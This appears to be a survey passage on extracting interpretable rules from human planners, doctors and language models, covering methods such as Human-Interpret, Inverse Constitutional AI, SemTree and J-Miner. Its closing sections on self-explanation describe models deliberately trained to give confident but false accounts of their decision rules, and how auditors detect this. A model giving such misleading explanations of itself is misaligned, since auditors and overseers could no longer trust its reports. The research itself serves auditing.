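Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, adapted AI-Interpret to people. Their program, Human-Interpret, builds artificial players that click roughly as the participants did, and then describes the artificial players. This gets around the lack of a teacher to query, because an artificial player can play as many rounds as the analyst wants. The program works as follows:

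1. Choose a number of strategies, K, and sort the participants' click sequences into K clusters. Each cluster has an artificial player that takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(w · f(s, a)). Here f(s, a) lists 19 features of the action, and w holds the cluster's weights. The program alternates between assigning sequences to players and adjusting the weights.
2. Make each artificial player always take its most probable action, which removes the noise, and let it play 128 rounds.
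3. Run AI-Interpret on these rounds to get a formula for each cluster.
4. Turn the formula into an ordered procedure with the words "until", "unless" and "next", using the recorded rounds to find which condition ends each step. Then delete predicates one at a time where this makes the participants' real clicks more probable.
5. Translate the procedure into English with a dictionary that has a phrase for every predicate.
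6. Repeat all this for each K from 1 to 20, and keep the set of descriptions with the best score.

In the paper's example, one cluster of players clicks on end nodes and stops when a 48 appears. AI-Interpret describes their clicks with the formula "the node is hidden, and it is an end node, and no 48 has appeared". The last condition changes during a round, while the others describe each click, so the fourth step rewrites the formula as the procedure "hidden end nodes, until a 48 appears". The dictionary then turns this into an instruction to click on unobserved leaves (end nodes) and repeat until the last node uncovers a 48.

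Players in another cluster reveal the three first-level nodes and then click in no obvious order. The formula for the later clicks can specify only that the nodes were hidden, and the translation ends with "Terminate or click on some random nodes and then terminate."

The score in the sixth step has to allow for slips, so that a stray click lowers a description's score without ruling the description out. Human-Interpret assumes that a participant follows the description with probability 1 − ε, choosing with equal probability among the actions it allows, and otherwise chooses with equal probability among the actions it forbids. At the start of a round, a participant has 13 possible actions: revealing one of 12 nodes, or stopping. The "until a 48" procedure allows six of these, which are the clicks on end nodes. With ε at 0.1, each end node has a probability of 0.15 and every other action about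 0.014, compared with 0.077 for each action under random guessing.

To stop the program from adding strategies endlessly, Skirzyński and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of observations, and L the probability of the data under the model. Lower is better in this form, so an extra strategy has to improve the fit enough to pay for its extra parameters. The sorting depends partly on chance, so they ran the whole program ten times and kept the strategies that appeared in at least seven runs.

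They also changed the test that a formula must pass. AI-Interpret accepted any formula that earned at least 70% of the teacher's return. If people earn 1 point where the best policy earns 100, a formula that earns 50 passes this test easily, but it describes someone else. Human-Interpret instead requires

|return of the formula − return of the artificial player| / best possible return ≤ 0.2

(The paper prints the difference without the absolute-value bars.) The best possible return here is 39.97, so a formula can earn about 8 points more or less than the player it describes and still pass. This is a loose test of similarity, because a player who reveals all six end nodes, instead of stopping when one shows 48, makes only 2.7 more clicks on average and loses 2.7 points.

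### Four strategies out of 79

The data came from 180 people who each played 30 rounds. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, had already spent about 120 days going through the participants' clicks by hand and had written down 79 strategies. Human-Interpret returned five strategies, four of which matched strategies on the hand-made list.

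| Strategy | Frequency, Human-Interpret | Frequency, by hand | Actions in the cluster that agree with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal end nodes until one shows 48 | 16.7% | 36.6% | 86% |
| The same, but finish each pair of neighbouring end nodes first | 31% | 0.36% | 89% |
| Reveal nothing | 22.6% | 13.2% | 46% |
| Click at random | 4.3% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Reveal all end nodes, pair by pair (no match) | 6.3% | – | 61% |

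The four matching strategies cover 51.3% of what people did, according to the hand-made labels. The biggest disagreement is in the second row. Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that most of these rounds were labeled by hand as the more general strategy in the first row, and their description does fit the clicks better than the hand-assigned one.

The published version, *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, reports a precision of 80%, or four strategies out of five, and a recall of 40%. Recall is calculated over the ten hand-made strategies that turned up at least once in 21 runs of the program; over all 79 strategies, it would be 5%. The rule of seven runs out of ten was chosen because it agreed best with the hand-made list, which a researcher with a new task would not have.

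The last column of the table comes closest to measuring fidelity. Weighted by frequency, about 75% of people's actions agree with their cluster's description, but this includes the random strategy, which every action agrees with. The weakest description is "Reveal nothing". It describes its artificial player perfectly, but fewer than half of the human actions in that cluster agree with it, so the clustering had grouped many people who did click with people who did not. A formula can match the artificial player closely and still describe people poorly if the artificial player does not behave like them.

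The unmatched strategy has a different cause. AI-Interpret used only 67% of the demonstrations, and Skirzyński and colleagues think the dropped ones showed when people stopped, so the resulting description had no stopping condition. As the arithmetic above shows, this omission would hardly affect the result of the test on returns.

In about 6% of rounds, people stopped after finding the second-highest value, 24, twice in a row. This strategy was among the three most important on the hand-made list, but the program could not have found it because none of its more than 14,000 predicates meant "second-highest".

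The researchers judge the English descriptions to be about as clear as the hand-written ones, but their evaluation included no reader ratings, and they wrote the short summaries of each strategy themselves. The time saving is easier to accept. The work took about 20 days, including two weeks spent analysing the problem and preparing the vocabulary.

The popularity of the "until a 48" strategy may not be strong evidence of how people plan without feedback. A third of the participants received feedback on every click to teach them the best strategy for the task, which is almost identical to "until a 48".

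### Doctors whose beliefs change

In the monkey task, the screen shows everything the player knows. A medical record shows which tests a doctor ordered and their results, but not what the doctor believed about the patient at the time. Two doctors can form different beliefs from the same result.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, built a model called Interpole that has separate parts for the belief and the decision. The belief b is a set of probabilities over a few hidden states, such as healthy, mildly impaired and demented. After action a and result z, it changes to

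b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(z | a, s′)

T is how likely the doctor thinks a patient is to move from state s to state s′, and O is how likely the doctor thinks result z is in state s′. This is Bayes' rule with the doctor's own assumptions, which may be wrong, in place of the true probabilities.

Each action a also has a point μₐ among the possible beliefs, and the doctor is most likely to choose the action whose point is nearest:

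π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η · ‖b − μₐ‖²)

The line halfway between two points is a decision boundary. If η is large, the doctor switches abruptly at the boundary, and if η = 0, the doctor chooses at random.

Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 30% chance of being impaired and then see a poor score on a memory test. 80% of impaired patients and 20% of healthy ones actually score poorly. The first doctor knows this and raises the estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%. The second thinks that only 5% of healthy patients score poorly and raises it to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035) = 87%. If both order a scan below 80% and make a diagnosis above it, the first orders a scan and the second makes a diagnosis. An auditor could show the second doctor which assumption to correct.

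But a third doctor, who understands the test but diagnoses at 60%, would also diagnose this patient. Telling a wrong belief from a low threshold requires cases where the evidence comes from something other than the test. If other evidence puts a patient's probability of disease at 70%, the second doctor orders a scan and the third diagnoses. Interpole estimates beliefs and boundaries together by looking for the most probable combination given the records and some prior assumptions, so it will return an answer even if the records contain no such cases.

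Interpole's main advantage over methods that infer what reward a person is pursuing is that it does not assume doctors are unbiased or choose well. It still assumes that the analyst can specify the hidden states in advance, that doctors' belief updates take the form of Bayes' rule, and that one set of beliefs and boundaries generated all the demonstrations. The last assumption is harder to justify if the records come from a whole hospital. Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real decisions in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. They report that policies derived by estimating rewards and assuming the doctor pursues them were of lower quality than Interpole's.

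*POETREE* (Pace and Chan, 2022) stays closer to an ordinary decision tree. In its probabilistic trees, an answer shifts the odds between two branches instead of sending every patient down one of them. Small changes to a question therefore cause small changes in the predictions, so the program can tune all the questions together by gradient descent. It adds branches as the task requires. A recurrent summary carries information between visits, so a patient's tree can change as the history grows. The method needs only past records. It assumes that the learned summary holds whatever the doctor remembered, but does not treat the summary as the doctor's beliefs.

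Pace and Chan report that the trees copied decisions more accurately than the best earlier methods on real and synthetic medical data, and were better for understanding those decisions. However, a question about the recurrent summary, a learned number that might sum up five visits, may be harder to read than a question about a blood result.

### Programs written by language models

All these methods require somebody to choose the features, predicates or hidden states. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to do this, which can write programs and draw on published theories of behaviour. In a typical search, the model is prompted with a description of the task and some of the best programs so far, and told to write a better one. The search then fits the new program's numerical parameters to people's choices, scores the program, and repeats the process.

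*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes two early systems. GeCCo, by Rmus and colleagues, prompts a language model to turn a description of an experiment directly into a model of the participants. CogFunSearch, by Castro and colleagues, keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify them, much as in evolutionary search. Both judge programs mainly by how well they fit the participants' behaviour.

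*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of search to compare people with language models at rock-paper-scissors. In an earlier study, 411 people had made 129,087 choices in 300-round games against 15 computer opponents with exploitable patterns. Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same opponents, and each model made 90,000 choices.

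The search used AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. Each candidate was a Python function that took the last round's moves and reward and returned the probability of each next move. The search started from a function that always gave each move a probability of one-third, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes. Every program got two scores. The first was the probability it gave to people's moves in games left out of the fitting. The second was its Halstead effort, which estimates how long code takes to understand based on its operators and operands.

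The researchers compared AlphaEvolve's programs with three baselines: random play, which is the best strategy in theory; an established type of learning model from behavioural economics, which they had extended to take account of the last two rounds; and a recurrent neural network. The programs predicted the moves of people and all four language models better than the first two baselines did. They matched the neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1.

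Many programs of very different lengths fitted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues picked the simplest one within 0.005 of the best score. The program for people learns how well each move does after each combination of moves in the previous round, and it also counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models keep a separate count for each of the opponent's previous moves, and the program for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. These three models also won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three models represent the opponent in a more complex way than people do, but they present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide.

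Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had much less behaviour to work with. Their method, ROTE, watches a player move around a small grid for about 20 steps, asks a language model for many Python programs that might explain the moves, and weights each by

p(program | moves) ∝ p(program) × Π p(move | situation, program)

ROTE gives the move a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other moves. With six possible moves and ε = 0.1, each wrong prediction reduces a program's probability by a factor of 45 relative to one that predicted the move correctly. ROTE then predicts the next move by a weighted vote of the best programs.

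Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for behaviours such as patrolling the grid or collecting green blocks, and generated 1,000 recordings from them. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts. They compared ROTE with a neural network trained on the recordings, a method that infers a player's goals and beliefs, and a language model that predicts the next move directly. ROTE was more accurate than all three for both scripted and human players, with gains of up to 50%. It also outperformed them in a household simulator where language models did chores. In a separate study, 25 people tried to predict the human players' moves, and ROTE did about as well overall. It was better at predicting repetitive routines like "up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at recognising a clockwise patrol.

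Scripts described the human players well, as expected, because the players had been told to follow a script. The experiment shows that the method can recover a routine from a few moves, but it can't show how much of ordinary behaviour is routine.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes people make on ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. After removing blank answers, copies and probable misclicks, they had 6,261 different wrong answers from 1,387 people.

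For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a language model the program for the correct rule, and the model proposed changes to up to eight lines that might produce the mistake. They ran the changed programs and kept those whose output matched the person's grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids. With fifteen attempts per answer, this method reproduced 49% of the mistakes, and 52.5% on the half of the puzzles with human-written programs. As a baseline, they tried every possible single-line change, more than 16 million in all, and reproduced 25.8%.

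The most common type of mistake, 45% of those reproduced, was using the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red. That shape is also the rightmost one in the first two examples, and many people coloured the rightmost shape red in the test. The programs for mistakes were also shorter than the correct ones. Some of this difference comes from the editing procedure, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers. The programs for mistakes were still 14 to 22 percentage points shorter.

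### Whether a program that fits shows how people decide

A weighted sum can predict a clinician's ratings without describing how the clinician thinks, and the same is true of a program that predicts people's choices. This is easier to forget with a program because its code has names like "opponent model" that sound like parts of a mind.

Some programs fit well by using information that people didn't have when they chose. In one of the experiments that Kwon and colleagues used, people choose among three options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the others 20%. If someone chooses completely at random, a program without such information can predict only a third of the choices correctly. A program that includes the identity of the best option and reads ahead in the data file to see whether the coming choice paid off can reach 53%, without describing anything about how the person chooses.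 It guesses the best option if the choice paid off and one of the others if it didn't.

DisCo, a system built by Kwon and colleagues, tests whether a program uses later data to make earlier predictions. It scrambles the later part of the data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. It also rejects programs that read the choice they are supposed to predict. Another component looks for redundant parameters. For example, if a program multiplies "sensitivity to reward" by "decisiveness", then 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 give identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish a sensitive person from a decisive one.

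The table gives DisCo's BIC scores, averaged over five runs, for people whose data were not used in the search. The program's parameters are estimated from the first half of each person's trials, and the score is calculated on the second half.

| Experiment | People | Standard model | DisCo, starting from an empty model | DisCo, starting from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage planning | 548 | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
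| Learning which option pays | 386 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Recognising words seen before | 1,358 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

DisCo improved on the standard model in every row. Starting the search from the standard model helped in the planning experiment but hurt in the other two. If the search had been converging on the one true mechanism, the starting point should have made little difference.

When Kwon and colleagues removed the check for cheating, the resulting programs tended to break the rules, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate measures of the same people's cognition. A relationship with those measures is better evidence about mechanism than fit alone, because the measures were not used to fit the parameters.

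Even a program that faithfully describes behavior can divide the work among its parts arbitrarily. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a repeating cycle. Counting its moves is useless because each comes up equally often. But the program that Wang and colleagues found for people also records which moves did well after each combination of moves, so it can learn that scissors wins after the opponent has played rock. It exploits the pattern without predicting the opponent's next move. The conclusion that people have a simpler model of the opponent therefore depends on which part of the program stores this information. The program also describes the average of 411 people, who may have used quite different strategies. The win rates are more reliable evidence. The three stronger language models did better than chance against two of the more complex opponents, while people did not.

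LeGris and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim. They altered programs to produce 148 wrong answers, so they knew the true program behind each one, and then ran their method on the answers. With up to three edits, it found a program that reproduced the answer in 99% of cases, but it found the program that had actually produced the answer in fewer than two-thirds. Different mistakes can lead to the same answer, as in one puzzle where single cells should grow into squares of a new colour. A square whose centre keeps the old colour might come from someone who recoloured only the background, or from someone who forgot to fill in the middle.

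This was a favourable test, because 124 of the 148 alterations changed a single line and the method could have found every true program. With real people, nobody knows whether the language can express the true rule. The method identified types of mistake more reliably than individual programs. It assigned 76% of the planted mistakes to the right type, so "people often use the wrong feature" is a safer conclusion than "this person coloured the rightmost shape".

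The puzzles allow another check, because each person had also seen worked examples. If a program is the rule that someone inferred, it should usually get at least one of those examples right. LeGris and colleagues found that the program did so for only 23% of the mistakes they reproduced. In some of the other cases, the person may have had a sensible rule and applied it badly, but a program that gets every example wrong is unlikely to be the rule they had in mind.

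On the human-written half of the puzzles, 41% of the programs that fitted only some of the examples fitted the first one or more, and 17% fitted the last. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people check their rule against the examples in order and stop early. But puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first, and a careless rule would then fit those whatever order people checked them in. Showing different people the same examples in different orders would distinguish the two explanations.

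## Recovering rules from language models and preference data

In the emergency department example, each patient was described by a set of yes-or-no facts. But a spam filter receives a message, and a person comparing two chatbot answers reads prose. Before the search for a rule can start, somebody has to find predicates, such as "the message promises money", and decide whether each one holds for each text.

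Single words are easy to use as predicates, but checking for "money" or "prize" would miss the promise of something valuable in "You have been selected for a gift". A language model can recognise that promise, but using one to find or check predicates makes the rule depend on a second black box.

### Principles written in plain language

Companies that train chatbots collect large numbers of preferences. For each one, a person or a model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the record contains the choice but not the reason.

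Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover the reasons as a short list of principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse problem starts with the choices and looks for the constitution c that

maximises agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

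Here p₀ stands for the recorded choices, p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when it is given c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is fidelity under another name, so this is the size-limited version of the general problem, except that the formula now includes M. The search has five steps:

1. Show a language model one pair of responses and the choice, and ask for principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Do this for every pair.
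2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Ask the model which response each principle favours in every pair, or whether it is irrelevant there, and compare these votes with the recorded choices.
5. Drop principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Keep the n with the most correct votes minus incorrect ones.

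The last two steps are essential because a principle that plausibly explains one choice often fails to explain others. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these steps with a random selection of principles, agreement fell in all four of their tests, in one case from 84% to 31%.

The table compares a model that follows the constitution with the same model asked just to pick the better response. Each of the first three rows uses the same 30 invented pairs to find the principles and to test them. The last two rows use AlpacaEval, a set of human choices, with 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 new ones to test them.

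| Preferences to recover | No principles | With the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| False, useless and rude answers | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices | 73% | 68% |
| Human choices, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The method clearly can recover unusual preferences, but its results on human choices are harder to interpret. With the constitution, the model matched 68% of these choices, slightly fewer than the unaided model, whose training had already given it similar preferences. Reversing the choices removes this advantage, and the constitution then helps a great deal. Even so, picking the opposite of whatever the unaided model prefers would match 72% of the reversed choices. In both AlpacaEval rows, then, a one-line instruction ("pick the better response" or "pick the worse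 one") has higher fidelity than the constitution.

A constitution can still reveal odd patterns in the data. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 choices from three collections. "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" applied to 12% of the AlpacaEval pairs and matched the human choice in 73% of those. In another collection, a principle favoring the "overly lengthy" response applied to nearly every pair and matched 57% of choices. They warn that the people choosing may never have had these principles in mind. A company training a model on these choices would want to know about the preference for length anyway, since the model could learn to pad its answers.

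Explaining why groups of people differ is riskier. In one test, Findeis and colleagues studied people from a region where the chatbot Mistral-7b ranks unusually high, using 30 comparisons in which these people had picked its answer over another chatbot's. The resulting constitutions favoured concise answers and matched 77% of the choices, compared with 58% for the unaided model. The researchers suggest that this group prefers Mistral-7b because it is concise. But Mistral-7b won all 30 comparisons, so the principles may only describe how it writes, and people elsewhere who picked it might produce the same constitution. Including comparisons in which the group rejected Mistral-7b would have made the test more informative.

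### The same words with a different reader

A list of principles needs a way to resolve conflicts between them before it can serve as a decision rule. Suppose a constitution favors accurate, short and friendly answers, and that response A is more accurate while response B is shorter and friendlier. A majority vote of the principles picks B, while an ordered list that starts with accuracy picks A. A language model told to follow the constitution will pick one of them based on reasons that are not in the constitution.

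*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles, using three collections of preferences and six language models. A model reading the constitution and a simple majority vote made the same choice only 73% of the time. The model matched 64.5% of the recorded choices, and the vote matched 60.7%.

The models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 73% of the time on which response it favoured. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time, so part of the disagreement between models is ordinary inconsistency, and the rest comes from different readings of the same principle.

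Findeis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave one constitution to several models. GPT-4o, which had written the constitution, matched 70% of the reversed human choices when using it, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku matched 59% and 60%. Both Claude models did far better than they had without the constitution, but they scored about ten points below GPT-4o with the same wording. A constitution's fidelity score therefore applies only to the model used to measure it, and a published rule is incomplete if it gives the principles without naming that model.

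Better wording helps somewhat. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones after showing a model where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the model and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the vote now matched the recorded choices almost as often as the model did (64.6% against 65.5%). The vote is therefore attractive for auditing, since anyone can check the final decision by counting once someone has recorded how each principle votes on each pair.

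### Trees of plain-language questions

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to fix how the answers combine. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) builds decision trees whose questions are ordinary sentences with written criteria. A language model, called the judge, answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program uses the judge's answers on a set of cases to grow the tree greedily. The program fits the tree to correct labels rather than to a teacher's decisions, so the scores below are task accuracy.

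The main test has 8,276 cases in which a person asks whether a written rule, such as one about tax credits, applies to them. The correct response is yes, no, irrelevant, or a request for more information. The best tree was right 67.7% of the time and used about three questions per case. The judge was right 68.2% of the time when it made the final decision directly, so breaking the decision into readable steps reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point.

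However, the tree works only with the judge it was built for. An earlier tree, built for a different judge, was right 47.9% of the time with this one. A new tree fitted to the new judge's answers reached 64.4%, and another round of questions raised that to the final figure. The two trees drew on different pools of questions, which may account for some of the gap. But the judges did answer questions differently. On one question, put to both for the same 5,243 cases, the earlier judge answered "no" 5,044 times and the new one 1,843 times, so they disagreed on at least 3,201 cases.

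A tree lets a reviewer trace a wrong decision to a particular question. A Chinese rule for online shops bans claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns the growth of minors. When the judge answered the whole rule as one question, it flagged all 18 violations among 65 listings, but also 24 compliant listings. A tree with a question about the claim followed by one about the exemption reduced the false alarms to five but missed three violations. In one of these, the judge classified the listing as being about minors, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing did not mention them. A reviewer can correct that answer without changing the rest of the tree.

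Reading the tree also showed that two of its questions had no effect on the decision, so a reviewer could delete them. The judge had to answer these questions in 1,786 of the test cases.

When the teacher is a language model, its decisions can supply the concepts for the rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) derives rules to imitate models that screen requests for harmful content. For each decision, a second model suggests concepts on both sides. When one screening model wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, the suggested concepts were "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless. The method keeps only concepts supported by words that affected the decision, then merges similar concepts into broader ones. The resulting rules read like "harmful if this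 concept is present, despite these others".

For the screening model Granite Guardian, these concept-based rules matched between 71% and 98% of decisions on seven test sets, and rules built from single words never did better. For Llama Guard, the word rules matched more decisions on four of the sets, although concepts are easier to discuss than lists of words.

### Signals read from inside the classifier

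All these methods use a language model separate from the teacher to check whether a predicate holds. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the predicates from the teacher's internal activity. Its main teachers are small language models, each trained further to sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every piece of the text has a long list of numbers attached to it. A technique called the Jacobian lens translates such a list into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. These are roughly the words that the numbers would push the model towards producing. J-Miner works as follows:

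1. At every position in the message and in each of the later layers, note the three words with the highest scores.
2. Turn each word into a yes-or-no variable: did it appear among the top three anywhere in this message? Leave out words that name the task or its labels, such as "spam", and words that appear in fewer than 3% of messages.
3. Rank the variables by how much more often they appear when the classifier gives one decision than when it gives the other.
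4. Take the top K and fit a short logical rule or a points table to the classifier's decisions.

Step 3 ranks variables by gap because the variable with the widest gap makes the best one-variable rule, measured by average agreement with the classifier across the two groups. Suppose "cash" appears in 80% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others, a gap of 0.7. The rule "spam if 'cash' appears" agrees with the classifier on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, for an average of 85%. In general, the best rule using a given variable has an average of ½ + gap/2, which increases with the gap.

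Finding the best combination is much harder. Gao, Huang and colleagues define the minimum number of variables for a tolerated disagreement δ as

K*(δ) = the smallest K for which some rule with K variables has disagreement ≤ δ

The proof that computing K* is NP-hard uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest groups, from a collection of overlapping groups, that together include every item. In the rule-finding version, each item becomes a spam message, and each group becomes a signal that appears in exactly the messages for that group's items. There is also one innocent message with no signals.

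For example, suppose there are five spam messages, with "click" in messages 1, 2 and 3, "cash" in 2 and 4, and "prize" in 4 and 5. A rule that makes no mistakes must use at least one signal from every spam message, since otherwise it couldn't tell that message from the innocent one. "Click" and "prize" together cover all five messages, and no single signal does, so "spam if 'click' or 'prize' appears" is a smallest perfect rule. The smallest perfect rule always corresponds to the smallest cover, so a fast general method for finding K* would also solve set cover, which is NP-hard.

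As with other rule searches, exhaustive search is feasible for small rules, so the researchers checked every variable alone and every pair. To match 90% of the classifier's decisions on the fitting data, a points table needs one variable for spam, two for toxic comments and three for formal writing. The other three tasks need at least three.

The next table gives fidelity on new texts. The first column shows how often a rule that always gives the same decision would match the classifier.

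| Task | Constant decision | One signal | Logical rule, up to five signals | Points table, 16 signals | Points table, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of short posts | 56.2% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
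| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 53.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

On average, one signal removes about half of the constant rule's disagreements and 16 signals remove about three-quarters, but one signal barely helps for sarcasm. Signals did better than literal words in all 24 combinations of four tasks and six classifiers from several model families. This advantage doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens, because two other ways of reading the internal activity gave slightly higher fidelity. The lens is useful for readability, since it produced complete English words for 63 of 64 selected variables, compared with 24 of 64 for a simpler lens.

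### Words that do not mean what they say

A reader could easily misunderstand a rule made of these signals, because when a signal appears, the message contains the word itself only about 10% of the time. In the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the signals include "worse" and "amazing", and the lens finds "amazing" at the word "soooo". When the researchers counted signals only in messages that contained the word, fidelity fell from 88.8% to 63.3%. In one of these rules, "not 'bad'" means that the lens did not detect the signal, whether or not the word is in the text.

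This limits what a person can do with the rule. A nurse can apply an admission rule from the chart, but nobody can apply a J-Miner rule by reading the message. Applying it requires the classifier or a substitute that predicts the signals from the text. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained a small language model as a substitute and ran the same rules on its predictions. Fidelity rose to 91.1%, even though the substitute got all 16 signals right in only 18% of messages, because its mistakes tended to push the score towards the classifier's decision. High fidelity with a substitute is therefore poor evidence that the classifier used the stated signals.

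Two further tests check more directly whether the original rules describe the classifier. The first uses the classifier's mistakes, because a rule that is merely good at the task would not repeat them. On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, the points tables made the same wrong decision 66.2% of the time. The tables of literal words did so 50.9% of the time, which is about chance.

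This shows that the signals carry information about the classifier's errors. The fitted weights add little. When the researchers kept the signals but fitted the weights to the correct labels, the tables still reproduced 63.7% of the errors, only seven fewer. The rules also match about 90% of the classifier's correct decisions but a much smaller share of its mistakes, which would matter most to an auditor looking for faults.

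In the second test, the researchers took the signal that contributed most to the rule's score for each text and deleted the words where the lens had detected it. The rule predicts which way the deletion should move the classifier's own score. In one toxic comment, the lens had detected the signal "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words reversed the classifier's decision, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

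Across the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time, compared with 48% when the researchers removed the same number of words at random. The gap ranged from about 7 percentage points for sarcasm to 21 for toxicity. The rules therefore identify words that matter to the classifier, but their predictions were often wrong. Deleting words often changes several signals at once, so the test cannot show that any one of them caused the decision.

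### Asking a model to state its rule

Asking a language model for its decision rules would be simpler than inferring them, but its answer can be wrong, as Claude's was when it described how it adds numbers. Researchers have since measured how often such descriptions can be trusted.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each made 100 decisions on behalf of each of 100 imaginary people. The researchers used policy capturing to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then asked the model to report those weights. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports about other decisions, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70.

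The models could therefore report their own weights with some accuracy, and training improved their reports. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, since 100 decisions give only rough estimates of the weights. But even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the weights unexplained, which is too much for an auditor who needs to know whether a particular attribute counted at all.

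*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models often cannot explain themselves accurately until they are trained to. The explanations had to predict facts about a model's workings, including which parts of the input mattered to a decision. A model trained to explain itself did better than a different model trained to explain it. If this holds more widely, a model's own account contains information that an outside observer would have trouble finding.

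Both studies trained models to be accurate. An auditor may face a model whose training encouraged a different story.

### Honest, absent and misleading explanations

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation by training 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow randomly generated decision trees. Each tree decides a question such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of the ten facts listed for each case. Because the researchers know each tree, they know exactly what a method should find.

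A third of the models were trained to give honest explanations, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third were trained to give confident explanations that cite a different tree, which shares no facts with the real one. The rest were trained only to make decisions.

An agent made of two larger language models then tried to work out each rule from ten random cases with the model's decisions and, in most versions, one extra source of information. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the agent predicted the model's decision correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

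| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No explanations | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
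| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were honest, reading them worked at least as well as any method that used the model's internals. The explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points, but not to near 100%, partly because each one covers only the branch of the tree that its case followed. A tree with four levels of questions has 16 branches, and ten random cases reach about half of them.

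Misleading explanations did surprisingly little harm. They lowered accuracy by about two points, which is within the margin of error, although the agent mentioned the irrelevant facts more often than expected by chance. The agent could check each explanation against the ten decisions, and a false account of which facts matter will usually conflict with some of them.

This suggests that even when nobody knows whether a model's statement is honest, researchers can treat it as a candidate rule and test it on new cases. By the earlier bound on chance error, 150 new decisions are enough for 95% confidence that a single stated rule's true disagreement rate is at most ten percentage points above the measured rate.

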